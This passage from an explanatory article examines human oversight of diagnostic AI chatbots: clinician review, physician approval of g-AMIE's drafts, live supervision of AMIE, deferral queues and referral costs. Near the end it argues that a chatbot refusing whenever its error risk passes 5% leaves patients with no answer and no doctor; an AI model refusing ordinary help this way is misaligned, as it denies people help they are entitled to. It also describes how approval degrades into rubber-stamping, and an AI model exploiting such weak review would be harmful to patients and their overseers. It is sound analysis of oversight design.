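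A clinician certified in emergency care did the same task on the 60 emergencies. The clinician's first diagnosis was right in 68.3% of cases, compared with 75.0% for the model in the run used for this comparison. By the end of the conversation, the clinician was right in 90% of cases and the model in 80%. The clinician then reviewed the model's whole sequence of decisions and rated 35 helpful, 5 neutral and 20 harmful. Of the 25 neutral or harmful ratings, 11 were for wrong diagnoses, and most of the others were for bad timing, never committing to a diagnosis, or changing a diagnosis after giving it. The ratings come from one person who could see the right answers, but they suggest that a system can be right fairly often and still do harm through the timing of its answers.

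### Requiring a clinician's approval

A developer can also avoid relying on the model's confidence by sending every case to a clinician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system, Google's g-AMIE. g-AMIE interviews the patient but must not give individual advice, and a second model checks each message for advice before the patient sees it. The system then writes a clinical note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads and edits both, then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

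The researchers tested g-AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. A group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions.

| Outcome | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
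| Covered the warning signs | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Top diagnosis right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

These results probably understate what the clinicians could do, because they don't normally withhold all advice during an interview. Even g-AMIE missed about a third of the warning signs that examiners wanted it to ask about. A supervising physician who reads only the note might not notice that a question was never asked.

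Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full consultation by text. They seem to have read the drafts, since they thought 40% of the sections needed edits likely to matter clinically. But according to independent physicians, the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. Approval keeps a licensed person responsible for the decision, but it didn't make the diagnoses more accurate in this test. The benefit could be larger for rare, serious errors, but 60 scenarios are too few to measure that.

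Google's study with real patients used a different kind of oversight, live supervision by a physician. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. A physician watched each chat and could stop it, for example if the patient became very distressed or seemed at risk of harm. None had to be stopped. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

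The patients saw AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before anyone corrected it, so this was supervision rather than prior approval. The supervision also occupied a physician for the whole chat, which would be hard to justify in routine care. The clinic had already excluded people who needed emergency care, so the absence of interruptions is weak evidence of how well the arrangement would work in an emergency. No study seems to have tested prior approval with real patients.

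### What a review costs

The cost rule treats the cost of a review as fixed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that experts have limited capacity, so the cost of deferring a case depends on how many others are waiting. If a clinic can review 100 cases a day and its system defers 150, the queue grows by 50 every day. The system then has to raise its threshold for deferring or rank the cases. The ranking should account for how harmful an error would be as well as how likely it is, so a 6% chance of missing a heart attack should come before a 30% chance of naming the wrong rash.

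Waiting for a review can also do more harm than the error the review would prevent. If a clinician doesn't read a message about chest pain until the next morning, it may be too late. In such cases the system should tell the patient to seek emergency care immediately, even if it also passes the case on.

Reviewers may also approve drafts without reading them properly. Suppose the model is wrong in 20% of the deferred cases and each missed error counts as a loss of 20. A careful review adds a loss of 1 and catches 90% of the errors, so the average loss is 1 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.4. A quick glance adds 0.2 and catches 30%, so the average loss is 0.2 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 3.0. That is not much better than the loss of 4 without any review, although the hospital's records would show that a clinician had approved every answer. Careless approval is a realistic worry because physicians readily accepted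 CORA's wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them. The physicians in the g-AMIE test knew they were in a study and were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. A hospital could measure the problem by adding a few drafts with known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch.

Telling clinicians only that a model abstained may make their decisions worse. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. Perhaps some took the abstention as a sign that there was nothing to find. If so, a handoff should explain why the model was unsure, for example that the patient hasn't said whether climbing stairs brings on the pain.

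Most people who ask a public chatbot about their health have no clinician available to review uncertain cases. If each of ChatGPT's 40 million daily health users asked one question and the system passed 5% of the questions to clinicians, they would have to review 2 million cases a day. At five minutes each, this would take about 21,000 clinicians working eight hours every day.

For these users, a company can replace deferral with referral to a doctor, but then the patient pays for the review. If seeing a doctor means an unpaid day off work and a large bill, a visit might cost 5 units instead of 1, and the chance of error that justifies a referral rises from 5% to 25%. A chatbot that declined to answer whenever its chance of error exceeded 5% would leave this patient with neither an answer nor a doctor. The chatbot would help more by answering and naming the symptoms that would make a visit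 worth the cost.
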